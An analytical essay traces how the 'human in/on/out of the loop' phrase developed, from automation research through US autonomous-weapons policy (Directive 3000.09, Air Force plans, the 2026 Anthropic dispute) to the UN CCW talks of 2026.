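- With decision support, the person decided after seeing the system's recommendation.
- With "consensual" automation, the system decided but needed the person's consent to act.
- With "monitored" automation, the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- With full automation, the system decided and acted, and the person had no part in it.

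The third and fourth conditions are levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's list under new names. After the participants had worked under one of the conditions, the expert system failed and they had to make the decisions alone. Endsley and Kiris measured how long those decisions took and asked questions to test situation awareness, Endsley's term for perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

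After the failure, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves all along. They also had poorer situation awareness: they had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but were less able to say what those facts meant. People who had worked at the intermediate levels, where they kept some part in the decision, were less affected. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People who watch a program choose a route don't have to work out how the facts bear on the choice, as they would if they were choosing it themselves.

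The participants in this task chose between alternatives, with no loop of correction like the one between a pilot and an aircraft. When Endsley and Kiris call them out of the loop, they mean that the participants lacked an up-to-date understanding. Wilson and colleagues also read the paper as being about a loop of information, not of control. By 1995 the phrase had therefore come to describe the operator's understanding rather than the structure of the system, which brought it closer to the everyday idiom about keeping people informed.

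A later experiment on a dynamic control task makes the advice to choose a middle level harder to follow. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each part to the human, the computer or both. Thirty people took part, and the automation failed several times. In normal conditions, performance improved most when the computer did the implementing, but people who had handed over that part recovered less well when the automation failed. Performance was worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, although "intermediate" suggests this kind of cooperation.

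So two systems in the middle of the scale can leave their operators in very different positions, because an operator who chooses actions for the machine to execute gets different practice from one who executes the machine's choices. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the hope that medium automation would give the benefits without the loss of awareness and skill, but reports that the few studies to test this systematically had somewhat mixed results. The 1995 result is good evidence that some involvement is better than none when people have to take over, but it doesn't identify one best level for every task.

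*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to testing the approval step by itself. In the experiment, 12 pilots always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, while a computer helped with targeting. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. Under partial automation, it found and identified the target but left the release to the pilot. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final decision. That fits the idea that people stay more alert to everything else when they still have something to do. But the sample was small, and a faster response on the monitoring task doesn't prove that the pilots judged the target well before they released the weapon.

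### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why the problem is so hard to solve through design. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave him the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate and expect him to take over when the automation fails. But the automation deprives him of the practice that maintains his skill. To act quickly, he also needs a current picture of the plant, which he used to build by controlling it. Failures are likely to happen when conditions are unusual, so he has to be more skilled than the average operator when he is most out of practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that if the computer is there because it can weigh more factors in less time than the operator can, he can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether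 the results look acceptable.

The same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* describes the automation conundrum: the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its operator is to know what he needs to know when he has to take over. When a machine fails every five years instead of every hour, its operator gets little practice at handling failures and may never have seen one before.

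Losing track of events matters more when an operator can veto an action than when she must approve it. Suppose a computer gives ten seconds' notice before it acts. An operator who has followed events needs two seconds to read the message and three to see that the action is wrong, so she can stop it in time. One who has lost track needs two seconds to read the message and 15 to work out what the system has been doing. She has the same authority to stop it, but she would press the button seven seconds too late. If the computer had to wait for her approval, she would have the 17 seconds she needs, though the delay itself could be dangerous.

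## The loop in US weapons policy

In a passage on the path to autonomy, the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicts that "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'". People overseeing armed drones would monitor how the machines carried out "certain decisions". Their job would be roughly that of an operator who has ten seconds to stop a computer before it acts.

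### From a circuit to a decision cycle

The loop in this passage is Boyd's decision cycle, the OODA loop. The Air Force expects that by 2047 technology will be able to shorten the cycle to "micro or nano-seconds". This loop consists of observations and choices about what to attack, whereas a gunner's circuit carried an error, the gap between the gun and the target.

McRuer and Krendel's instructor pilot took 0.14 seconds to respond when he could act as a simple amplifier. A cycle lasting one microsecond would run 140,000 times before he moved the stick. Nobody could approve or veto each cycle. A person "on" such a loop can only let it run, stop it or change its instructions.

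In the same passage, the U.S. Air Force expects drones that react this fast to turn the loop into a "perceive and act" vector. A vector points one way, so the process no longer returns to its start, and it has no separate step for deciding. Boyd's own sketch also has a line that runs straight from orientation to action. But Boyd was describing people who already understand their situation, while the Air Force has in mind a machine that outperforms people the way a chess master outperforms proficient players. Either way, there is no longer a decision step at which the system could stop and ask someone.

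The Air Force also expects advances in AI to let systems make combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input", which later writers called out of the loop. It leaves political and military leaders to decide whether to allow this, when such machines are appropriate and who answers for their mistakes. Commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their personnel. People monitoring the mission could override the system or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously". Even if a command took effect that quickly, the person giving it would need time to realise that something was wrong.

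For the near term, the Flight Plan keeps the older wording and describes automating basic flight profiles "with man in the loop". The Air Force hoped this automation would cut the number of operators needed for flights to and from a mission by up to 40%. This man in the loop already does much less than the pilot in McRuer and Krendel's experiment, because the aircraft fly the routine parts themselves.

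Anderson and Fort date the use of "on the loop" for monitoring to 2011, but the Flight Plan is at least two years older. The Air Force put both phrases in quotation marks and didn't claim to have invented either, so an earlier use may well exist. Senior officers already used the older terms. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) quotes the British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, who insisted that "the human, the commander, the analyst" had to stay in the loop because somebody must judge whether an attack is proportionate. DiNapoli's text dates the remark to 2008, but his footnote gives 2003. Burridge's loop includes several people, none of whom needs to be steering anything.

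Besides speed, unreliable radio links are a reason to give a machine more freedom. The U.S. Air Force concedes in the Flight Plan that there is "never a 100 percent guarantee" that a message will reach the other end. If the link fails, an operator who has only a veto can't stop the drone from firing. An enemy could therefore turn an on-the-loop weapon into an out-of-the-loop one by jamming the link, unless the designers had programmed the weapon to stop when it lost contact. The Air Force wanted to keep developing crewed aircraft alongside drones in case the links failed or politicians refused to allow autonomous strikes.

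### How long a veto lasts

Defence against missiles is the clearest case for letting a machine act first. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 20 km away that is flying at 1,000 m/s. It will arrive in 20 seconds, but the crew can't spend all of that time thinking. The system needs a few seconds to confirm what it has detected, and the interceptor needs time to reach the missile while it is still a safe distance from the ship. The time left for a veto is

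$$\text{veto window} = \frac{d-r}{v} - \frac{r}{u} - t$$

where $d$ is the distance at which the radar first sees the missile, $v$ is the missile's speed, $r$ is the distance from the ship at which the interceptor has to hit it, $u$ is the interceptor's average speed, and $t$ is the time for detection. If detection takes 4 seconds and an interceptor averaging 500 m/s has to hit the missile 2 km out, then

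$$\frac{18{,}000}{1{,}000} - \frac{2{,}000}{500} - 4 = 18 - 4 - 4 = 10 \text{ seconds}$$

These figures are invented, but they give the same ten seconds as the example at the end of the last section. In that example, the operator who had lost track of events needed 17 seconds to judge an action, while the one who had followed them needed five. If the ship had to wait for the first operator's approval, the missile would hit one second before she decided.

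Doubling the missile's speed cuts the window from ten seconds to one, because detection and the interceptor's flight still take eight seconds in total. If three missiles arrive together and each needs five seconds of attention, even the well-informed operator can judge only two of them in the original ten seconds. An airliner flying at 250 m/s that the radar first detects at the same distance would leave 64 seconds. A designer could therefore require approval before the ship fires at slow targets and give the operator only a veto over shots at fast ones, provided the radar measures speed correctly.

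The computer's speed makes little difference here. If it decided in a microsecond instead of a second, the operator would gain about a second. This weakens the Flight Plan's argument, because a machine that can decide in a microsecond doesn't have to act a microsecond later. The crew of a drone that has circled a building for three hours has plenty of time to approve a strike, however fast the drone's processor is. The argument is stronger when the other side's weapons limit the time to respond, as they do for the ship, or when both sides have automated and each fears being slower.

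In February 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from "human in the loop", or sometimes "the human is the loop", to "human on the loop" so that it could act "at the speed of relevance" (quoted in DiNapoli). Machines would do what they can and should do, and the system would identify the key areas where people have to decide for ethical reasons. His version of "on the loop" therefore includes some decisions that wait for a person, which most writers would call "in the loop".

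### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported that month that the directive's stated aim was to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The directive lists human error, faulty software, degraded communications and enemy hacking among the causes of failure. It classifies weapons by who selects the target and what the operator can still do afterwards. It does not use the loop terms that Human Rights Watch used to classify weapons in the same month.

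An earlier US missile-defence statute, from the late 1980s, did not use the loop metaphor and instead required an "affirmative human decision". The word "affirmative" makes clear that the system must not fire if nobody acts, whereas "in the loop" doesn't specify what should happen in that case.

The Congressional Research Service has since attached loop terms to the directive's classes. The loop terms in the table below come from its *Defense Primer* (2026), and the last column follows from the definitions.

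| Class of weapon | What the operator does | Loop term | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects individual targets or specific target groups | In the loop | The weapon has nothing to attack |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Monitors the weapon and can halt an attack | On the loop | The weapon attacks |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon | Out of the loop | Once active, the weapon selects targets and attacks |

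The semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles. An operator chooses a ship, launches the missile and can turn to something else while a feedback loop inside the missile corrects its course. An engineer of the 1960s would have said that the designer had taken the operator out of that loop, but in the Congressional Research Service's terms the operator is in the loop because he selected the target.

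The directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as some wire-guided missiles. Their operators close the loop themselves, as the gunner did with his handle. So although people routinely describe the policy in loop terms, it excludes the weapons that have a human in the loop in the original sense. It also excludes mines, which explode without anyone's involvement at the time.

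For the weapons it covers, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term in a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service. The right level can vary between weapons, and between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

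A commander might meet this standard by sending an autonomous weapon into a stretch of sea hours before it finds an enemy warship, if she has good reason to believe that only enemy warships are sailing there. An operator who approves every target is in the loop, but he might not meet the standard if he doesn't understand the screen. To prevent this, the directive requires adequate training and displays that trained operators can readily understand.

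The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. Within those limits, an autonomous weapon can continue without further input.

Some weapons need a second review by senior officials. Three of them must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and the department needs another round of approvals before fielding it, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. As at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's list, people must agree before anything goes ahead, but here they agree to a type of weapon, long before anyone knows whom it will be used against.

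The department revised the directive in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news report, described the directive's core as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. According to Breaking Defense, he also said that one aim was to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of what the directive says.

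### What officials say it requires

That common understanding was still missing in 2026. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official says that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong by the Congressional Research Service's definitions, because the directive provides for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The service notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons.

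The official's claim is true if the loop includes the person who activates the weapon. But by that definition, any weapon that somebody switches on has a human in the loop, so the claim rules out almost no weapons.

DiNapoli collects similar statements. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Pelini was talking about rules of engagement, which can forbid the use of a weapon that the department is free to build, so his statement doesn't contradict the directive. Craig Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke more broadly in 2024, saying he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for "every autonomous decision".

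DiNapoli takes Martell's remark as a sign that the department had changed its approach. It may have, but the quotations don't establish that, because each refers to a different set of decisions and all three could be true under a single policy. Pelini meant the decision to shoot down a drone. "Every autonomous decision" might include each small correction to a drone's course, and the official who spoke to NOTUS promised a human only for "critical operational decisions".

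### The case against the phrase

Joseph Chapa, a Defense Department official, had already objected to the phrase in a 2024 essay, *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*. According to DiNapoli, Chapa argues that a person's place in relation to the loop depends entirely on how one draws it. Chapa applies General Norman Schwarzkopf's "mother of all briefings", a press conference about the 1991 Gulf War, to an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones, and argues that the swarm could count as in-the-loop, on-the-loop or out-of-the-loop.

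The same operation can have a human in, on or out of the loop, depending on what "the loop" refers to. Suppose a general orders a hundred drones to destroy the tanks in a valley. An officer watches on a screen and can recall them, and each drone finds and attacks a tank by itself. If the loop is the decision to attack the valley, the general is in it, because no drone leaves without his order. If the loop is the attack as a whole, the officer who can recall the drones is on it. If the loop is one drone's choice of one tank, humans are out of it.

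The directive's definitions handle this case better, though not perfectly. If the general picked out a particular column of tanks, a human has selected a "specific target group" and the swarm looks semi-autonomous. If he chose only the valley and left the drones to attack whatever tanks they found, the swarm is autonomous. An order to destroy "all the tanks now in the valley" falls between these cases and is hard to classify, but the definitions at least make clear that the disagreement is about who selected the targets.

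DiNapoli makes the same objection with adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it gets too close to the one in front. A driver who sets the system, cancels it and steers is in the loop of driving the car. If the loop covers only speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. His next example is the Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will accompany fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, compared the fighter pilot to someone "calling plays" in American football. DiNapoli finds it tempting to describe such a pilot as on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of it. The pilot's classification may change again if the uncrewed aircraft leaves its task to deal with a sudden threat to the pilot.

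DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum standard for what the human contributes. A sharper definition of the loop would help with the earlier cases, but it wouldn't meet this objection. NOTUS repeats reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared the work, so each may have had much longer to consider an attack. "Human in the loop" would apply equally well whether they had an hour or ten seconds for each target.

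DiNapoli also complains that attention to the loop distracts policymakers from human work done earlier and encourages them to "slap a human in" at the end, a phrase he takes from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. Early in the Iran campaign, according to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Someone asked to approve an attack on a "military facility" has no reason to refuse unless they can check the label, so the earlier work of keeping records current would have been the better protection.

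DiNapoli's broadest complaint is that the loop poorly describes how people and machines work together. He wants the department to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting instead, and believes the department already applies something similar, though disjointedly. But he allows that loops may be useful for describing "solitary, isolated, and defined decision-making cycles" involving machines.

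The ship's defence against a single missile fits that description. It starts when the radar detects something and ends when the missile is intercepted or hits the ship. "On the loop" conveys fairly accurately that the operator can stop the interceptor but doesn't have to launch it. Elsewhere, officials could in principle make the phrase clear by naming the decision every time, but the phrase would then be redundant. If a rule already requires a person to approve each target before the weapon fires, adding that the person is "in the loop" gives the reader no further information.

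### Why nuclear policy kept it

The White House did use the phrase about a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which is about as isolated and defined as a military decision can be. A 2024 framework on AI in national security, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

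The wording probably survived because the usual objections to it are weaker for nuclear weapons. Few readers will wonder which decision is meant or who is supposed to make it. The case for waiting for a person is also stronger. A ship may be lost if its crew fail to approve an interceptor in time, whereas nuclear weapons are not launched by default, and a mistaken launch could be far worse than a delay. The U.S. Air Force had singled out nuclear weapons in 2009, when it warned that autonomous nuclear strike might become technically feasible before the safeguards were ready.

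Even so, the 2024 wording covers more than one loop. "Informing" the decision could include the work of analysts who check whether a warning of an attack is genuine, and "executing" it involves the crews who carry out the order. If a program filtered the radar data badly and the analysts missed the error, the president could start a war over a false alarm while fully in the loop. The framework extended the rule to the people who inform the decision, and so addressed some of the earlier work that DiNapoli says the loop hides.

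The framework may no longer be in force. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which probably includes the framework. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. This ban specifies the prohibited act without referring to a loop, but it appears narrower than the 2024 rule because it leaves out the actions that inform or execute the decision.

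### The dispute with Anthropic and the missing revision

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions became part of the argument. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" as another name for "human out of the loop", so the dispute was over whether Claude could run a weapon with no human selecting or approving its targets.

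Militaries currently use such models differently, to analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. If a person then selects a target and a guided missile hits it, the missile is at most semi-autonomous. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover the model at all.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS uses the term to mean the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. Under that definition, a program could be an autonomous weapon even if every missile it assigned were an old-fashioned one. "Chain" is a more useful image than "loop" here because people can ask about each link. Air Force planners divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage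 and assess. A model might do the first four while a person controls only the fifth.

By 1 October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline that ran alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

On 5 June, Trump had signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The update was to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for contract clauses or other means to prevent companies from blocking or disabling AI systems on which the military depends. It doesn't mention Anthropic, but it was signed about four months after the dispute began.

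The memorandum doesn't mention a loop, but it requires AI systems to be "controllable", which means that someone can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". This is feedback in Wiener's sense, and a supervisor on the loop provides it too. The definition doesn't specify whether the correction must come in time to stop an attack or only before the next one.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive had become public by early December. A revision could still exist, because the law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but that notice may not be public. The 2023 version remains the latest public one.

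The department has moved faster on the weapons themselves. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. If humans are to be on the loop, more of these systems will require more people to supervise them.

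An October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that this isn't assured. Its auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although a 2021 departmental memo encourages it. Without monitoring, nobody would know when to override the system. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to support a general conclusion.

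The Senate's bill would extend the directive's standard from weapon systems to the planning of attacks. Besides its nuclear provision, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This could cover a model that only suggests targets, even if a person selects every one of them. NOTUS observes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, and the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when the article appeared. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, would welcome a law that makes human beings central to decisions about the use of force.

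## UN weapons talks and the move to human control

In November 2012, the month in which the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divided robotic weapons into three classes:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human's command.
- A human-on-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force by itself, but a human operator oversees it and can override it.
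- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction.

All three definitions are about the same two acts, selecting a target and attacking it, which diplomats came to call the "critical functions" of a weapon. Human Rights Watch tied the loop to these acts and so avoided some of the confusion that Chapa complained about 12 years later. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is still an in-the-loop weapon if it can't fire without a human command. Steering a ship by hand doesn't put a sailor in the loop of a deck gun that selects its own targets.

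Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if a human could formally override it but supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The ship's crew in the last section had ten seconds to veto an interceptor, and one second when the incoming missile flew twice as fast. The weapon is on-the-loop by definition in both cases, though Human Rights Watch would presumably have called it fully autonomous in the second. The three classes include no test for how much supervision is enough.

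### Why pressing a button is not enough

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes explained the idea with two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells her to, without clearly understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any real sense. If the second premise is right, some weapons with a human in the loop are not under human control.

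Suppose an operator's screen shows a dot on a map, the label "military truck" and two buttons, "attack" and "reject". A new dot appears every ten seconds. Her commander wants a written explanation for each rejection but none for an attack. The weapon never fires without her command, so it belongs in Human Rights Watch's "human-in-the-loop" class. But she can't tell a truck from a bus, has no time to find out, and has a strong reason to press "attack". Giving her an hour for each dot wouldn't help much if she still had no picture of the vehicle.

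Roff and Moyes wanted predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and a system of accountability. Only the judgment and the chance to intervene resemble a position in a loop, and the rest depends on engineers, trainers and courts. In comments on a draft of the UN text, Article 36 (2025) still thought the draft had two main shortcomings. One was that it did not clearly require users to adequately understand a system and its likely effects where they use it.

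The weakness of the phrase "meaningful human control" is that "meaningful" doesn't specify how much control is enough. Two governments can both support meaningful human control even if one thinks the operator needs live video of every target and the other thinks a good briefing before launch is enough.

### Judgment or control

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. They began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts.

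In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018), most of the 88 states taking part wanted treaty negotiations, while Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed work on any new measure. France and Germany suggested a non-binding political declaration.

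The United States explained its objection to "control" that month in the same working paper where it called "appropriate" a flexible term. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if he approved the machine's recommended strikes by reflex. Conversely, a pilot may have no control over a guided missile once it has left the aircraft, but the missile carries out his decision more accurately than an unguided bomb would. On this view, states should care about human judgment over the use of force, and more manual control may not improve that judgment.

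Roff and Moyes used nearly the same example, an operator who presses a button without thinking. Both sides used it to show that requiring a human action isn't enough, but they disagreed about what else to require. Suppose a commander with excellent information sends out a weapon that will search an area for 12 hours and can't be recalled. She has exercised judgment, but whether she has control depends on how well she can foresee what will enter the area near the end of the search.

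In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles that avoided choosing between the two words. They affirmed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and referred to "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. All members could accept this wording because it settled so little, but it extended the discussion beyond the moment of attack to include design, testing and training.

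Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations at the CCW's 2021 Review Conference, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed to ten more days of talks instead. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's expert group had agreed by 2023 that states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration and scope of its operations.

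### The rolling text

From 2024 the group worked on a draft that diplomats called the rolling text. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised it after each round of comments. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) A weapon is still covered if a human has set the target's parameters, for example by telling it to look for tanks.

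This definition excludes any weapon that needs a person's command for each attack, so every weapon it covers is on-the-loop or out-of-the-loop by Human Rights Watch's definitions. Yet the same text provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The two passages are compatible only if a human can control an attack without being in the loop when it happens. The following table lists the main ways states should ensure this judgement and control, and whether a loop position could express each one.

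| What states should ensure | Could a loop position express it? |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Partly. It could require a human decision, but not a legal assessment |
| The people responsible can anticipate the weapon's effects | No |
| Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks | No |
| The system can't significantly change its mission without human intervention | Yes, with a human in the loop for changes to the mission |
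| People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself | Partly. "On the loop" covers the person's power to stop it |
| The weapon operates only inside a defined perimeter and against military objects | No |
| Realistic testing, training for operators, and measures against automation bias | No |

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The operator who approves every dot on her map may have this bias, and moving her from "on the loop" to "in the loop" would not remove it.

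The provision on deactivation also helps when an enemy jams the radio link, because a weapon that shuts itself down after losing contact, or after two hours, doesn't need a signal from its supervisor. The text lets states use self-deactivation either with a human stop command or instead of one. That makes sense underwater, where communication is difficult, but it means the text doesn't always require a human on the loop either.

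A simple calculation shows what the limits on time and area can achieve. Suppose a weapon searches for military trucks, and civilian vehicles that look like them turn up at a rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches an area $A$ for $T$ hours and wrongly attacks a fraction $p$ of the lookalikes it meets, then

$$\text{expected mistaken attacks} = \lambda \times A \times T \times p$$

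In an invented example, a weapon encounters 0.02 lookalikes per square kilometre per hour and mistakenly attacks one in 100 of them. During a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres, it would encounter four lookalikes and make an average of 0.04 mistaken attacks. During a 24-hour search of 400 square kilometres, it would encounter 192 and make an average of 1.92 mistaken attacks, 48 times as many. If nobody supervises the weapon, the human is out of the loop in both cases. Limiting the weapon to one attack per mission would also prevent a second mistake, however long the search lasted.

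None of these limits changes $p$. In a statement on what it calls "boxed autonomy", iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, likewise says that limits in time and space may help a commander mitigate harmful effects inside the box but don't make the system itself more predictable. The real risk may also vary more by time and place than the formula assumes. A market that opens at eight could fill an empty road with trucks, so a commander needs to know when and where the weapon will search, not just for how long.

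The United States had objected in 2025 to the central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, its delegation said that the term was new and not a requirement of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how parties fight a war. It also argued that states interpret such terms differently, and wanted the group to describe existing legal duties and specific measures in detail. The criticism of vagueness is fair, but by the end of that year the text listed specific measures. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* says that in September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text.

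### "Control and human judgment"

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Paragraph 36 of the July draft of its final report contained the requirement for human judgement and control and the measures for achieving it. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph and to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". That week, the chair instead suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgment".

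Reversing the words matters because "human judgment and control" can mean that humans do both, while in "control and human judgment" the control might come from something else. A timer that switches a weapon off after two hours is a kind of control, even though no person acts when it runs out. According to the machine transcript of the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs.

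Greece's delegate preferred the original phrase but could support the new one for nearly the opposite reason. He understood the rest of the text to make clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that a reference to humans exercising control "directly or indirectly" could make their involvement "merely remote or procedural". The new wording made agreement possible but allowed the underlying dispute to continue.

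One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore said this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. The objection is strong for a ship under missile attack but weaker for a drone that circles for hours.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, didn't ask for constant control either. Its delegate said the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. For a torpedo that searches for targets by itself, this could mean choosing waters with no civilian ships, limiting how far it can travel and making sure it sinks harmlessly afterwards, without anyone having to watch it.

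The more important disagreement was over whether states could choose among the measures. The ICRC insisted that all of them were required, though the details could vary, and pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Canada thought that the measures should depend on context and did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Under Canada's reading, a state could decide that a well-tested weapon doesn't need a time limit, while under the ICRC's it would have to set one, which could be, for example, two hours or two weeks.

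### Which weapons the report covers

In the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explains paragraph 25, which defines the weapons. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. The paragraph makes an exception for a target, or a "specific group of targets", that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined. His example was a particular formation they had identified. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the exception doesn't apply.

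This test helps classify the general's order to destroy "all the tanks now in the valley", which was hard to classify under the US directive. If nobody has identified those tanks, the machines will determine which objects are tanks, so the definition probably covers the drones. The test doesn't require deciding whether the general is in, on or out of a loop.

The definition could include weapons that navies have long used. In a 2024 submission, the United States said that its own, similar definition was meant to describe systems such as Aegis and Phalanx, which defend ships and which militaries had employed "for decades without controversy". States with such systems have a reason to resist a rule requiring a human to approve each shot.

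### The report of 4 September

The experts adopted their report by consensus, but it isn't legally binding. The official date is Friday 4 September, although the talks went on into the early hours of Saturday. The chair had proposed on Friday afternoon to "stop the clock", which probably explains the difference.

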